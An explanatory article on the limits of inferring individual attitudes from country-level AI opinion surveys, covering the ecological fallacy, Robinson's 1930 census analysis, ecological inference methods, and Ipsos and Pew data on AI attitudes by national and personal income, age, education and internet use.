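# What cross-national AI opinion surveys can and cannot show about individuals

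## What a cross-national AI survey measures: countries and individuals

Cross-national surveys of attitudes to artificial intelligence ask samples of adults in many countries the same questions at about the same time. Polling firms, research institutes and universities run them, and governments, companies and journalists use the results to compare public opinion across countries. *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), the fifth annual study by the market research company Ipsos, reports whether products and services that use AI excite people in 32 countries or make them nervous. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) reports the balance of concern and excitement about AI in daily life in 25 countries. The World Values Survey, an academic study of beliefs, now includes a question on whether AI is good or bad for humanity. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari,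 2026) analyses provisional answers from 40,960 people in 24 countries. The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG run a survey on trust in AI.

These projects all survey individuals, but most readers see the results as a list of countries with one percentage beside each. The best-known pattern in these lists is linked to national wealth. The Economics Observatory, a British website that explains economic research to the public, writes that richer countries are "consistently more pessimistic about AI's impact". Its chart plots Ipsos polling against gross domestic product (GDP) per person, adjusted for local prices. In every country below about $36,000 per person, the public expects more benefits than drawbacks from AI. The United States, Switzerland, the Netherlands and Norway are among the most cautious countries, while Singapore is an exception, both rich and optimistic.

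That is a statement about countries, and small changes of wording turn it into a statement about people. Voronoi, a website for data graphics, placed Ipsos figures beside GDP per person and concluded that "wealthier populations are more skeptical". "Populations" here still means countries, but many readers will take it to mean wealthier people. Ipsos tells its readers that whether they are positive or sceptical "depends on where you live", which applies differences between country averages to a single person. Pew Research Center found that awareness of AI rises with a country's GDP per person and wrote that "people in higher-income nations" have tended to hear more about it. This is correct because it covers everyone in those nations, whatever their own income. A chart of country averages contains no evidence for the different claim that higher-income people have heard more about AI.

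### Two levels and two slopes

Individual-level comparisons are between people, while country-level comparisons are between countries, each represented by a single average or percentage. In *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), the sociologist W. S. Robinson distinguished correlations among individuals from ecological correlations, which are correlations among groups. In an AI survey, a correlation between countries' average income and their average trust in AI is ecological. The ecological fallacy is to assume from this correlation that income and trust are related in the same way among individuals.

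The same distinction applies to slopes. The within-country slope is the difference in an attitude associated with a one-unit difference in some trait among people in the same country. The between-country slope is the difference in countries' average attitudes associated with a one-unit difference in their averages of the trait. An invented survey of three countries, with three respondents in each, shows how much the two slopes can differ.

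| Country | Respondents' incomes ($1,000) | Their trust in AI (0–100) | Average income ($1,000) | Average trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30, 40, 50 | 55, 60, 65 | 40 | 60 |
| B | 50, 60, 70 | 45, 50, 55 | 60 | 50 |
| C | 70, 80, 90 | 35, 40, 45 | 80 | 40 |

Within each country, trust is 5 points higher for each extra $10,000 of income, so the within-country slope is +5. Average income rises by $20,000 and average trust falls by 10 points from A to B and again from B to C, so the between-country slope is −5. The last two columns alone show a perfect negative correlation, which might lead a reader to conclude that richer people trust AI less, but that is false in all three countries. The two slopes can differ because something other than personal income separates the countries. For example, of the two people who earn $50,000, the one in A has a trust score of 65 and the one in B has a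 score of 45.

The same pattern can occur in real data. *Introduction to Multilevel Analysis* (Snijders, 2009) includes a study of 260 bank employees in 31 work groups. Employees with more control over their work than others in their group reported slightly fewer health symptoms (a correlation of −0.19), but groups with more control on average reported more symptoms (+0.31).

Research on meaning in life offers a closer parallel to the AI case. Oishi and Diener reported in 2014 that people in poor nations have a greater sense of meaning than people in wealthy ones. In *Mind the level* (2014), Kuppens and Pollet reanalysed the data using both GDP per person and each respondent's own income. They found that people with higher incomes reported slightly more meaning, the opposite of the national pattern. They did not dispute the correlation between nations, but objected that the original article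 tested theories drawn from individual psychology on national data.

Attitudes to AI may well show the same reversal between individuals and countries. Pew Research Center found that people with less education and infrequent internet users are especially likely to be more concerned than excited about AI. Yet in Ipsos polling, people are more pessimistic in richer countries, where they have more schooling and spend more time online on average.

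### How the two slopes combine

An analyst could also pool all nine invented respondents, ignore their countries and fit one line. To see what slope results, split each person's income into the average for the country and the person's distance from that average. The distances sum to zero inside each country, so the two parts are uncorrelated. The variance of income therefore divides exactly into a part between countries and a part within them, and so does the covariance of income with trust. Since a regression slope is a covariance divided by a variance, it follows that

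pooled slope = w × between-country slope + (1 − w) × within-country slope,

where w is the share of the trait's variance that lies between countries. Hait (2026), in *Aggregation Distortion in Multilevel Mediation*, states the result for grouped data of any kind and credits it to Mundlak's work of 1978. In units of $10,000, the three country averages have a variance of 2.67 and the distances from them a variance of 0.67, so w is 0.8. The pooled slope is 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 5, or −3.

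Now suppose that incomes inside each country are more unequal, so that the poorest respondent earns $30,000 less than the national average and the richest $30,000 more, while the country averages and both slopes stay the same. The variance within countries rises to 6, w falls to about 0.31, and the pooled slope becomes +1.9. Its sign has changed even though the relationship between income and trust is the same as before, both within and between countries. A pooled slope always lies between the within-country and between-country slopes, as Friendly, Monette and Fox (2013) point out in *Elliptical Insights*, but its position depends on how much the trait varies within countries and between them. Adding a few very poor countries to a survey can therefore change the pooled slope.

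Hait notes that the identity holds when the between-country slope is calculated with each country weighted by its number of respondents. A survey with equal samples in every country meets this condition without adjustment. A survey that weights India and Belgium by their populations has a different w and a different between-country slope. If the within-country slope differs from country to country, the identity uses a weighted average of those slopes, and estimating how much they vary requires a multilevel model.

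An analyst with only the country averages knows just one term on the right-hand side of the equation, the between-country slope. National statistics on inequality might supply w, but the pooled and within-country slopes would still be unknown, and one equation cannot determine both. In the invented survey, the averages would be the same even if trust fell with income inside each country or did not vary with it at all. Friendly and colleagues simulated this situation with five groups of ten observations. The group averages are identical in both versions of their simulation, but the correlation inside every group is +0.87 in one and −0.87 in the other.

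Group averages can sometimes give the right answer about individuals. For a trait that people either have or lack, *Monotone Ecological Inference* (2025) proves that regression on group averages recovers the true difference between people with and without it only if, among people alike in the trait, the outcome does not vary with how common the trait is in their group. In an AI survey, the equivalent condition would be that people with the same income have the same trust in AI, on average, whether they live in a rich country or a poor one. The two respondents with $50,000 in A and B break this condition. In a real survey, though, country averages would not show this. *Ecological fallacy and covariates* (2015) explains that the residuals of the fitted line are uncorrelated with the group figures by construction, whether or not the condition holds. An analyst without data on individuals has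 to assume that it holds, or else assume the direction of the departure and accept a range of possible answers.

People also make the opposite error, which statisticians call the atomistic fallacy. If better-off people trust AI more within each country, it does not follow that richer countries trust it more.

### How much of the variation lies between countries

The intraclass correlation is a standard measure of the share of variation in an attitude that lies between countries rather than within them. Snijders defines it as the between-group variance divided by the sum of the between-group and within-group variances. It also equals the correlation between the answers of two people picked at random from the same group. Here the intraclass correlation refers to the attitude, whereas w in the slope identity refers to the trait.

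The published Ipsos table is enough for a rough calculation of how much of the variation lies between countries. For a yes-or-no answer such as "excited", coded 1 and 0, the total variance is p(1 − p), where p is the overall share of people who are excited. That is 0.25 when p is 50% and 0.24 when p is 40% or 60%. The variance between countries is the variance of the 32 country percentages. For excitement, these have a standard deviation of about 16 points, and 0.16 squared is 0.0256. Dividing this by the total variance gives an intraclass correlation of between 10% and 11%. The other 89% or 90% of the variation is among people who live in the same country.

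This figure is approximate for two reasons, though neither is likely to change the general picture. First, sampling noise adds to the spread between country percentages, which raises the intraclass correlation. Snijders describes this as variability spilling over from individuals to groups. With 500 respondents per country, the noise would add only 0.0005 to the variance, about a fiftieth of the observed variance between countries. Second, careless or unstable answers increase the variation within countries, which lowers the intraclass correlation. When Snijders corrects the bank data for unreliable measurement, the figure for job control rises from 0.37 to 0.39.

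For comparison, about 24% of the variance lies between countries in *Citizens and conspiratorial anti-science beliefs*, a study of 38 European countries. *Well-Being and Social Capital on Planet Earth*, which covers 142 countries, reports a between-country share of 7% for positive feelings and 24% for people's evaluation of their lives as a whole. The share for excitement about AI is towards the lower end of this range, though the scales differ and a yes-or-no answer is a crude measure.

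Differences between countries can still be large when they account for only ten or eleven percent of the variation. If the average country has 50% of people excited, a country one standard deviation below it has 34% and a country one standard deviation above it has 66%, a gap that would matter to governments and advertisers. But if we draw one person at random from each of these two countries, they give the same answer 45% of the time, and 12% of the time only the person from the less excited country is excited.

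The ecological correlation can also be very strong when the intraclass correlation is small, because an ecological correlation ignores all variation within countries. If GDP per person had a correlation of −0.8 with the country percentages, national wealth would account for 64% of the variance between countries but less than 7% of the variance among respondents.

### Descriptions, associations and causes

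A statement about AI attitudes and national wealth can describe countries, report an association among individuals, or make a claim about causes. People often cite the same chart to support all three.

"A smaller share of the public expects benefits from AI in Norway than in Malaysia" is a statement about countries. Country percentages are the right evidence for it, provided that respondents resemble each country's population and understood the question in the same way. These percentages are also all a legislature needs to find out whether its public is warier of AI than a neighbouring country's. The ecological fallacy does not arise in these comparisons because they are not about individuals.

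"Older people are more concerned about AI than younger people in the same country" describes an association among individuals, so testing it requires individual answers. The evidence for it is good. According to the Economics Observatory, adults aged 50 and over are more likely than those aged 18 to 34 to report concern in every country Pew surveyed, including Britain (46% against 31%) and Greece (59% against 18%). Flanders and Nungsari warn that claims of this type can be of several kinds, and that evidence for one kind is not evidence for the others. A trait may predict attitudes well across all respondents, social groups may differ in their average attitude, or the association between a trait and an attitude may change from one setting to another.

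Neither a country-level nor an individual-level correlation establishes that wealth makes people distrust AI. Rich countries differ from poor ones in many ways besides wealth. For example, their populations are usually older. Suppose two countries have identical attitudes at each age, with Britain's 15-point gap in concern between old and young, but one has 20 percentage points more of its people in the older group and correspondingly fewer in the younger. Concern will be 3 points higher in that country even though national wealth has no effect on anyone. With Greece's gap, the difference would be about 8 points. Age alone could therefore produce part of the pattern, but it could hardly explain the difference between the United States, where half of adults are more concerned than excited, and South Korea, where Pew Research Center found that 16% are.

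Some explanations for the differences between countries concern national circumstances, while others also have implications for individuals. The Economics Observatory takes several from a study of 14,000 workers in 31 countries, in which workers in more developed countries were less optimistic about AI's economic impact. One is that poorer countries see AI as a way to modernise their industries, which could be true whatever the pattern among individuals within a country. Another is that workers in richer countries have more experience of information technology and so know more about its dangers. If so, the more experienced people within any one country should be more worried. Pew found instead that less frequent internet users are more concerned. This is evidence against the simple version of the explanation, but it is not conclusive, because Pew asked about daily life rather than the economy,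 and people who already like new technology may go online more for that reason.

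## The 1930 US census: inferring individuals from group totals

Robinson's 1950 paper used the 1930 US census to test whether ecological correlations can substitute for correlations among individuals. The census covered 97.3 million people aged ten and over, of whom 3.9 million were illiterate. The illiteracy rate was 16% among Black Americans and just under 3% among white Americans. Even so, the correlation between being Black and being illiterate was only 0.203 among individuals, because most Black Americans could read and most illiterate people were white.

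Robinson also calculated the correlation from percentages for the 48 states and for the Census Bureau's nine divisions, which are groups of neighbouring states. He did the same for foreign birth.

| Correlation of illiteracy with | Individuals | States | Census divisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being Black | 0.203 | 0.773 | 0.946 |
| Foreign birth | 0.118 | −0.526 | −0.619 |

The percentages for an area come from two totals, such as the number of Black residents and the number of illiterate residents. The individual correlation depends on how many people belonged to both groups, and many different overlaps are compatible with the same totals. Robinson also gave the exact relationship between the two kinds of correlation. It is the counterpart for correlations of the slope identity in the previous section:

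r = ηX ηY × rE + √(1 − ηX²) √(1 − ηY²) × rW

Here r is the correlation among all individuals, rE is the ecological correlation, and rW is the average correlation among individuals within the same area. The squares of ηX and ηY are the shares of variance in the trait and in illiteracy, respectively, that lie between areas. If both shares are 10%, ηX ηY is 0.1, so an ecological correlation of 0.9 contributes only 0.09 to r.

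Merging states into divisions lowers both shares, because larger areas contain more varied people. Robinson showed that merging usually raises the ecological correlation, as it does in both rows of the table. A high correlation across countries is therefore weak evidence of a strong one among individuals. For example, Pew Research Center reports a correlation of 0.81 between countries' GDP per person and the share of adults who have heard a lot about AI.

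For foreign birth, the correlation with illiteracy changes sign between individuals and states. Immigrants were more often illiterate than people born in the United States (10% against 3%), yet states with more immigrants had less illiteracy because immigrants had settled mainly where the native-born population was more literate. In the New England, Middle Atlantic, East North Central and Pacific divisions, which drew many immigrants, 2.7% of people were illiterate, compared with 5.8% in the rest of the country.

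Two invented states show how this works. In the first, immigrants make up 20% of the population, and 10% of immigrants and 2% of natives are illiterate, so the overall rate is 3.6%. In the second, immigrants make up 2%, and 10% of immigrants and 6% of natives are illiterate, so the overall rate is 6.1%. Immigrants are more often illiterate than natives in both states, but the state with the larger share of immigrants has the lower overall rate.

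Researchers who rechecked the state figures in 2011 found that Robinson had used the wrong data, and put the correlation for foreign birth at −0.46 instead of −0.526. The corrected correlation is still negative, and it doesn't change Robinson's argument. He concluded that ecological correlations cannot validly replace individual ones. He allowed that the two could be equal in theory, but only if the correlation within areas were at least as strong as in the whole population, which he thought almost never happened.

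### Contextual effects

Robinson assumed that researchers who correlated areas wanted to know about individuals. The main reply to his paper is that areas can matter in their own right. A contextual effect is a difference that a feature of a group makes to its members, beyond the effect of their own characteristics. In the previous section's invented survey, people with the same income have trust scores 10 points lower for every extra $10,000 in their country's average income. If their surroundings cause that difference, the negative country-level pattern reflects a real effect of countries on people and is not just a distortion of the individual-level pattern.

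Subramanian, Jones and colleagues (2009), in *Revisiting Robinson*, returned to the 1930 census to look for such effects. They fitted a multilevel model that treated race and foreign birth as characteristics of individuals and school segregation laws as a characteristic of states. Differences in racial and immigrant make-up could not explain the large differences in illiteracy between states. After they accounted for state, the association between illiteracy and an individual's race or foreign birth was considerably weaker, so part of the national gap in illiteracy between Black and white Americans came from where they lived. Illiteracy was higher in states with segregated schools among both Black and white residents, and the difference was larger for Black residents.

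According to an article from Harvard Medical School, the state figures by race were available to Robinson, two pages after the figures he took from page 1219 of a census volume. The researchers accepted his arithmetic but objected to the lesson that later scientists drew from it, that only data on individuals deserve analysis. They call the resulting error, studying individuals while ignoring the circumstances they share, the individualistic fallacy.

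Two commentators replied in the same journal. The sociologist Glenn Firebaugh agreed that both levels should be studied, but pointed out that Robinson had warned only against inferring individual relationships from group figures. Oakes reanalysed the question with more information on people's social and economic position. In *Response* (2009), Subramanian, Jones and colleagues write that the reanalysis led to the same finding, but they reject much else in Oakes's comment, including its treatment of the history of segregation and of causal inference.

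Oakes's check makes it less likely that differences between residents explain the result. But it cannot separate the effect of the school laws from the other ways that states with these laws differed, such as poverty and low spending on schools. The evidence that a person's state mattered is therefore stronger than the evidence that these laws were the reason. National AI laws raise the same problem, because countries that regulate AI heavily also differ from others in many ways.

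A contextual effect can lead to the ecological fallacy. Firebaugh's example was the 1968 presidential election, in which the segregationist George Wallace did better in areas with more Black residents. Kuriwaki and McCartan (2026), in *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference*, plot his vote by county and show that his share rose with the Black share of the population in North Carolina but fell with it in South Carolina. A survey of the time found that only 0.3% of Black voters in the former Confederate states had voted for Wallace. White voters supported him more where more Black people lived, so a reader of the North Carolina totals could easily have attributed white voters' support for him to Black voters.

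### Bounds

Researchers after Robinson looked for ways to recover individual behaviour from totals, a task known as ecological inference. Their methods all start from an accounting identity. Suppose that a share X of an area's people belong to some group, that a share B1 of the group has a certain attitude, and that a share B2 of everyone else has it. The share Y of the whole area with that attitude is then

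Y = X × B1 + (1 − X) × B2.

The totals give X and Y, but not B1 or B2. In 1953 Otis Dudley Duncan and Beverly Davis noted that B1 and B2 are shares, so they must lie between 0 and 1, and that this limits their possible values. B1 must be at least the larger of 0 and (Y − (1 − X))/X, and at most the smaller of 1 and Y/X. Swapping X and 1 − X gives the limits for B2.

Robinson's figures for New England can be used to check the method against the actual rates. The division had 76,000 Black residents, 6.6 million white residents and 244,000 illiterate people. All of the Black residents could have been illiterate, or none, so the totals don't narrow their possible illiteracy rate at all from the full range of 0 to 100%. But the number of illiterate white residents must have been between 168,000 and 244,000, which puts their rate between 2.5% and 3.7%. The actual rates were about 5% for Black residents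 and 3.6% for white residents.

The same calculation works on Pew's 2025 survey, with people who had heard or read a lot about AI as the group and "more concerned than excited" as the attitude. In the United States, 47% of adults had heard a lot and 50% were more concerned. Of every 100 adults, the 50 who were more concerned could include all 47 who had heard a lot, or none of them. The share who were more concerned could therefore be anything from 0% to 100% among people who had heard a lot, and from 6% to 94% among everyone else.

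| Country | Heard a lot | More concerned than excited | Possible concerned share, heard a lot | Possible concerned share, everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 47% | 50% | 0–100% | 6–94% |
| Japan | 53% | 28% | 0–53% | 0–60% |
| South Korea | 21% | 16% | 0–76% | 0–20% |
| India | 14% | 19% | 0–100% | 6–22% |
| Kenya | 12% | 31% | 0–100% | 22–35% |

In India, only 14 of every 100 adults had heard a lot. Of the 19 who were concerned, between 5 and 19 must therefore be among the other 86, so the possible share of concerned adults in that group spans about 16 points. For any attitude, this range can be at most X/(1 − X) wide, where X is the share of adults who had heard a lot. Bounds are thus most useful for describing the majority in countries where few people have heard much about AI. They are least useful for finding out whether people who know more about AI worry more or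 less, the question a public information campaign would raise. These ranges leave out sampling error, which would widen them by a few points.

### Goodman's regression

To get a single answer instead of a range, an analyst must add an assumption. In 1953 the statistician Leo Goodman proposed assuming that the rates B1 and B2 are the same in every area, and he developed the idea in 1959. Under this assumption, the accounting identity is a straight line, Y = B2 + (B1 − B2) × X. In ecological regression, an analyst fits this line to data from many areas and reads off B2 where the group's share is 0% and B1 where it is 100%.

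The assumption fails in the two invented states. Immigrants' illiteracy rate is 10% in both, but the natives' rate is 2% in one and 6% in the other. A line through the two points gives a rate of 6.4% for natives and −7.4% for immigrants. Impossible estimates like this are a known weakness of the method, but they are also a useful warning that the assumption may have failed. Kuriwaki and McCartan add that chance can produce them even when the assumption holds, if the line extends far beyond the data.

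Goodman's regression gives estimates between 0 and 100% when applied to the percentages Pew published for its 25 countries. Concern is higher on average in countries where more people have heard a lot about AI, though the correlation is modest (0.36). The fitted line implies that 53% of people who have heard a lot about AI are more concerned than excited, compared with 26% of everyone else. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that learning about AI doubles a person's chance of being more concerned than excited.

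There are good reasons not to believe this. The bounds rule out a constant rate of 26% among people who had not heard a lot. In India, that rate would mean that 22 of every 100 adults had not heard a lot and were concerned, but only 19 of every 100 were concerned at all. South Korea's figures are also incompatible with it. The estimate that 53% of people who have heard a lot are concerned extrapolates far beyond the data, since no country in the survey has more than 53% who have heard a lot, and its 95% interval runs from about 32% to 73%. Pew's breakdowns within countries also suggest the opposite relationship, because young adults, people with more education and near-constant internet users have generally heard more about AI and are less often mainly concerned. That evidence is also indirect because it compares groups, though the groups live in the same country.

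Kuriwaki and McCartan show that Goodman's condition is stricter than it needs to be. The rates may differ between areas as long as they do not vary with the group's share, which is the condition from the previous section, or with the area's population. They compare this to a randomised experiment, because the regression works if the make-up of areas is as good as random. When it is not, an analyst can control for other characteristics of the areas, but has to let B1 and B2 each vary with them. This still assumes that, among areas alike in these characteristics, the rates are unrelated to the group's share.

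However, controls can remove the variation that the method needs. Kuriwaki and McCartan consider controlling for each county's enslaved population in 1860 when estimating the Wallace vote. That would make the assumption more believable, but the 1860 figure predicts the Black share of the population in 1968 so closely that the regression would become unstable. Pew's data have a similar problem. An analyst would want to control for national wealth, but GDP per person has a correlation of 0.81 with awareness, so it accounts for about two thirds of the variance in awareness between countries. That would leave only the remaining third, spread over 25 observations, for estimating the rates.

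### King's method and its critics

In *A Solution to the Ecological Inference Problem* (1997), the political scientist Gary King combined the bounds with regression. *The Statistical Foundations of the "EI" Method* (McCue 1999) describes the steps. King assumed that each area has its own pair of rates, and that all the pairs come from one bell-shaped distribution, cut off so that no rate falls below 0 or above 1. He first estimated the two averages, two measures of spread and one correlation that describe this distribution. Each area's totals restrict its pair to a line, and some points on that line are more likely than others under the distribution. King drew many points at random from the line and averaged them to estimate the area's rates. He then averaged the estimates across areas, weighting each by the size of the group there.

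New England's totals allow almost any rate from 0 to 100% for its Black residents, so their estimate would come almost entirely from the other divisions. The estimate for white residents would come almost entirely from New England's own totals. The method never gives an impossible rate, but where the totals allow a wide range, the estimate is only as reliable as the assumption that areas resemble one another.

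*On "Solutions" to the Ecological Inference Problem* (Freedman, Klein and colleagues, 1998) tested King's method on data for which the true answers were known. The method's estimates were far from the truth and similar to those of Goodman's regression, and its diagnostic checks did not reveal the errors. The neighbourhood model, a simpler rule which assumes that people in the same area behave alike whatever their group, was more accurate. In the paper's example, a Hispanic candidate wins 90 votes in a precinct of 100 Hispanic and 400 other registered voters. The neighbourhood model attributes 18 of the 90 votes to Hispanic voters because they are a fifth of the electorate.

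In *The Future of Ecological Inference Research* (1999), King replied that his critics had misunderstood his approach and their own analyses, and had refused to share their data and software. McCue reports that King used simulated examples to argue that the critics had misapplied his checks, and that they replied that King had refused to share data first. In *Rejoinder to King* (1999), Freedman and colleagues accepted that the method works when its assumptions hold, but maintained that its checks cannot distinguish these cases from those where it fails.

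The neighbourhood model's success in those tests does not justify using it generally. Applied to the 1968 election, it would imply that Black voters supported Wallace at the same rate as their white neighbours. The deeper difficulty is that the neighbourhood model and Goodman's regression can fit the same totals while implying opposite things about individuals. *Sixty Years of Goodman's Identity* argues that this problem is not hopeless and proposes a more general form of the regression as a test between the two models.

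Later work supports the critics on the main point. Kuriwaki and McCartan simulated 20 precincts that met the assumptions, where one group's true rate was 50.8%. Goodman's regression gave 50.9% and King's method 51.1%. They then added one unusual precinct, where that group made up 90% of the population and all its members behaved alike. The true rate rose only to 53%, but the regression estimate was wrong by more than 40 percentage points, and King's was not much better. On real election data with known answers, every method they tried tended to overstate how differently racial groups vote, even with controls.

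### When ecological inference is worth using

In a press release carried by Newswise (1997), King said that ecological inference is necessary when surveys are unavailable, unreliable or too expensive. Scholars first raised the problem in 1919 because they wanted to know how women would vote, and nobody can now survey the voters of that year. Secret ballots hide individual choices, and people do not always answer truthfully about controversial subjects such as race. *Assessing and adjusting for bias in ecological analysis using multiple sample datasets* adds the example of rare diseases, for which a survey would find too few cases. If a country held a referendum on an AI law, analysts might have to infer how different groups had voted from local totals.

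Even then, the method works much better for electoral precincts than for countries. A state can have thousands of precincts, and some consist almost entirely of one group, so the regression line does not have to extend far beyond the data. An international AI survey covers a few dozen countries, none of which consists almost entirely of people who have heard a lot about AI.

These methods are rarely needed when a survey's individual answers are available. In June 2025 Pew asked the same 5,023 American adults how much they had heard about AI and how they felt about it. About 2,360 had heard a lot. Counting how many of them were more concerned than excited gives the share among all American adults who had heard a lot to within about 2 percentage points, or somewhat more after allowing for the survey's weights. The totals alone are consistent with any share from 0 to 100%. Where the organisation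 publishes only national percentages, asking for the individual answers is usually better than modelling them.

The exception is a pair of questions that Pew asked different samples. In March 2025 it asked Americans whether they trusted their country to regulate AI, and 44% did. It asked about awareness and concern in June. Based on the two percentages alone, the share of the more concerned half of Americans who trust the country to regulate AI could be anywhere from 0 to 88%.

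## Ipsos AI Monitor: national income and personal income

Much of the evidence that richer countries are warier of AI comes from one series of surveys, the Ipsos AI Monitor. For the June 2026 edition, Ipsos surveyed 23,532 adults in 32 countries. In China, 83% of respondents said products and services that use AI excite them, as did 79% in India, but only 29% in Great Britain and 26% in Canada. Ipsos' *AI is making the world more nervous* (2023) had already called the divide between enthusiastic emerging markets and wary high-income countries a constant of its surveys.

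The Economics Observatory chart comparing AI attitudes with GDP per person uses older data than the 2026 Monitor. Its Ipsos figures come from Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, a yearly collection of AI statistics, which included results up to 2024. The 2025 results appeared in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

In the chart, every country with an income below about $36,000 per person, close to that of Malaysia or Chile, is optimistic. Above that line, some countries are optimistic and others pessimistic. South Korea, like Singapore, is well above the line, and 74% of its respondents in 2026 were excited about AI products. Low national income has therefore predicted optimism better than high national income has predicted pessimism.

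The gradient is also much weaker in Pew Research Center's 2025 survey. The World Bank classifies 16 of Pew's 25 countries as high-income and nine as middle-income. Averaging Pew's published percentages gives 36% more concerned than excited in the high-income countries and 32% in the middle-income ones, with 16% more excited than concerned in both groups. People in middle-income countries more often gave no answer, and excluding those who didn't answer narrows the gap in concern to 2 points. The share who are more concerned than excited is 48% in Brazil, about the same as in the United States, and below 30% in Germany and Japan.

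Two differences between the surveys could explain this. Pew asks people to weigh concern against excitement, whereas Ipsos asks about each feeling separately. In South Korea, 61% told Pew that they were equally concerned and excited, and many of them would presumably tell Ipsos that AI excites them. Ipsos also interviews mainly urban or better-educated people in several poorer countries, while Pew's samples are nationally representative. The national gradient runs in the same direction in both surveys, but its size differs greatly between them.

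### The gradient among individuals

In the same 2026 Monitor, Ipsos found that people with higher incomes were the least nervous about AI and the most positive, contrary to the pattern among countries. The 2023 release describes both patterns. High-income countries were wary, but people with higher incomes or more education tended to trust AI more and be more excited about it.

Better-off people might be more positive about AI partly because they benefit more from it at work. In the 2026 figures, 70% of workers in high-income households said that AI had saved them time at work in the previous 12 months, compared with 60% in middle-income households and 54% in low-income ones. But people who like AI may also use it more, and better-paid jobs offer more tasks that it can speed up.

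Opinions about AI can differ widely by income within a single rich country. Quinnipiac University (2025) asked Americans in April 2025 whether AI would do more good or more harm in their day-to-day lives. Overall, 38% expected more good and 44% more harm. In households with incomes above $200,000, 60% expected more good and 30% more harm, compared with 26% and 59% in households below $50,000. A reader who knew only that the United States is rich and sceptical of AI would probably have guessed that richer Americans were more sceptical than poorer ones.

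Ipsos does not define its income groups in its summary of the 2026 results, and survey organisations define such groups differently. Many rank people against others in their own country. The survey company GWI warns in its data guide, *Global Purchasing Power Segmentation*, that many people in its "High" segment in Malaysia are significantly less well off than members of the "Low" segment in Switzerland. *What is Work For?* (2026), a survey of 8,234 working-age adults in four democracies, also sorts households into three income groups. The high group contains 29% or 30% of respondents in every country, which would be very unlikely if one dollar threshold applied to all four. The alternative, a common threshold, puts most people in rich countries in the top group and most people in poor countries in the bottom one.

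Ipsos found that the high-income group was the most positive about AI. The slope identity from the first section shows that, under either definition of high income, this implies a positive average relationship between income and attitudes inside countries. If each country has about the same share of its people in the high-income group, almost none of the variance in group membership lies between countries, so the gap between high- and low-income people is roughly an average of the gaps inside each country. With a common threshold, the high-income group would include many respondents from wary rich countries, whose answers would pull its average down. If the group were still the most positive, the gap inside countries would have to be even larger. Either way, this is an average over 32 countries, and income could have no effect, or the opposite one, in some of them.

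### Age, education and internet use within countries

Pew did not publish AI attitudes by personal income, but it compared people by age, education and internet use within each country. The age differences vary greatly in size.

| Country | Heard a lot about AI, ages 18–34 | Heard a lot, ages 50+ | More concerned than excited, ages 18–34 | More concerned, ages 50+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 68% | 20% | 18% | 59% |
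| Japan | 77% | 39% | 14% | 38% |
| Italy | 63% | 34% | 34% | 58% |
| Brazil | 34% | 13% | 32% | 60% |
| United Kingdom | 56% | 27% | 31% | 46% |
| United States | 60% | 38% | 47% | 54% |

The age gap in awareness is statistically significant in every country except South Africa. The age gap in concern is significant in 19 of the 25 countries, although the Economics Observatory wrote that it was significant in all of them. In ten of those 19, older adults were less likely to answer the question about concern. Pew's percentages include people who did not answer, so the age gap among those with an opinion is probably wider than the published gap.

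Pew found no significant age gap in concern about AI in Turkey, India, Indonesia, South Korea, Kenya or Nigeria, so an age gap measured in Europe does not hold everywhere. In each of these six countries, 21% or fewer of adults had heard a lot about AI. Age may divide opinion only once a technology is widely discussed, although Mexico has an 18-point gap and only 19% of adults there had heard a lot.

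In about half of the countries, people with less education are more likely to be mainly concerned about AI. Pew draws the line between "less" and "more" education below upper secondary school in middle-income countries and above it in high-income ones. Someone whose schooling ended with upper secondary therefore counts as more educated in Indonesia and less educated in Germany. The comparison shows how attitudes vary with a person's educational standing within a country, but not whether the same schooling goes with the same attitude everywhere.

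Differences by internet use are also large. In Greece, 20% of people who are online almost constantly are mainly concerned about AI, compared with 52% of people who are online less often. In Poland, 68% of near-constant users have heard a lot about AI, compared with 26% of less frequent users. Near-constant users are more likely to have heard a lot about AI in every country Pew surveyed.

Pew found a correlation of 0.81 between a country's GDP per person and awareness of AI, and within most countries better-educated people have also heard more about it. Countries where more people have heard a lot about AI are somewhat more concerned on average, but in many countries the people who have heard a lot are more likely than others to be more excited than concerned. In South Korea, 39% of those who have heard a lot are more excited than concerned, compared with 19% of those who have heard a little.

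### Three explanations for the national gradient

Within countries, attitudes toward AI become more positive as income rises, but average attitudes are more negative in richer countries. People's income relative to their compatriots cannot explain both patterns by itself. If optimism depended only on relative income, perhaps because those at the top expect to gain from any new technology, it would rise with income in every country. But all countries would have the same average optimism, because the average person's relative position is the same everywhere. Something that differs between countries must lower the average in the richer ones.

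The study of workers that the Economics Observatory cites offers leapfrogging, exposure to risk, and the kinds of jobs at stake as possible explanations. Each has implications for people within the same country as well as for national averages.

The leapfrogging explanation is that people in poorer countries see AI as a way to modernise industries and make up for missing skills, while people in richer countries think more about losing their jobs. If people hope to benefit personally, those with fewer skills should be the most optimistic, at least in poorer countries. Ipsos found in 2023 that highly educated adults were more optimistic about AI's effects than people without a college education. That counts against personal hope as the explanation, though an average across 31 countries could hide the expected pattern in the poorest ones. If people instead hope that AI will benefit their country,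 rich and poor citizens could be equally optimistic, and differences within a country would not count against this explanation.

The 2023 survey does not fit well with the other half of the account, that fear of displacement is greater in rich countries. Ipsos asked workers whether they expected AI to change their current job and whether they expected AI to replace it. Both expectations were most common in Southeast Asia and least common in Northern Europe, with differences of up to 50 points. But people can expect to lose a job without fearing it. In a fast-growing economy, someone may expect to leave their current job for a better one. Younger workers also expected more disruption than older ones, and younger people were more optimistic about AI.

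Ipsos already asks separately about a person's own job and the national economy, so its questions could test leapfrogging more directly. If people in poorer countries are optimistic because they expect AI to modernise their country, their lead in optimism over people in rich countries should be larger for the economy than for their own jobs. The test would have to compare people with similar jobs and schooling, since the two populations differ in both.

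**Exposure to risk.** The argument is that workers in richer countries have more experience of information technology and therefore know more about its dangers. There is good evidence that they have more experience. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (2025) found a Spearman correlation of 0.83 between GDP per person and the share of people who use AI. A Spearman correlation compares countries' ranks on the two measures, and 1 means they match exactly. In most high-income countries, between 25% and 45% of people use AI.

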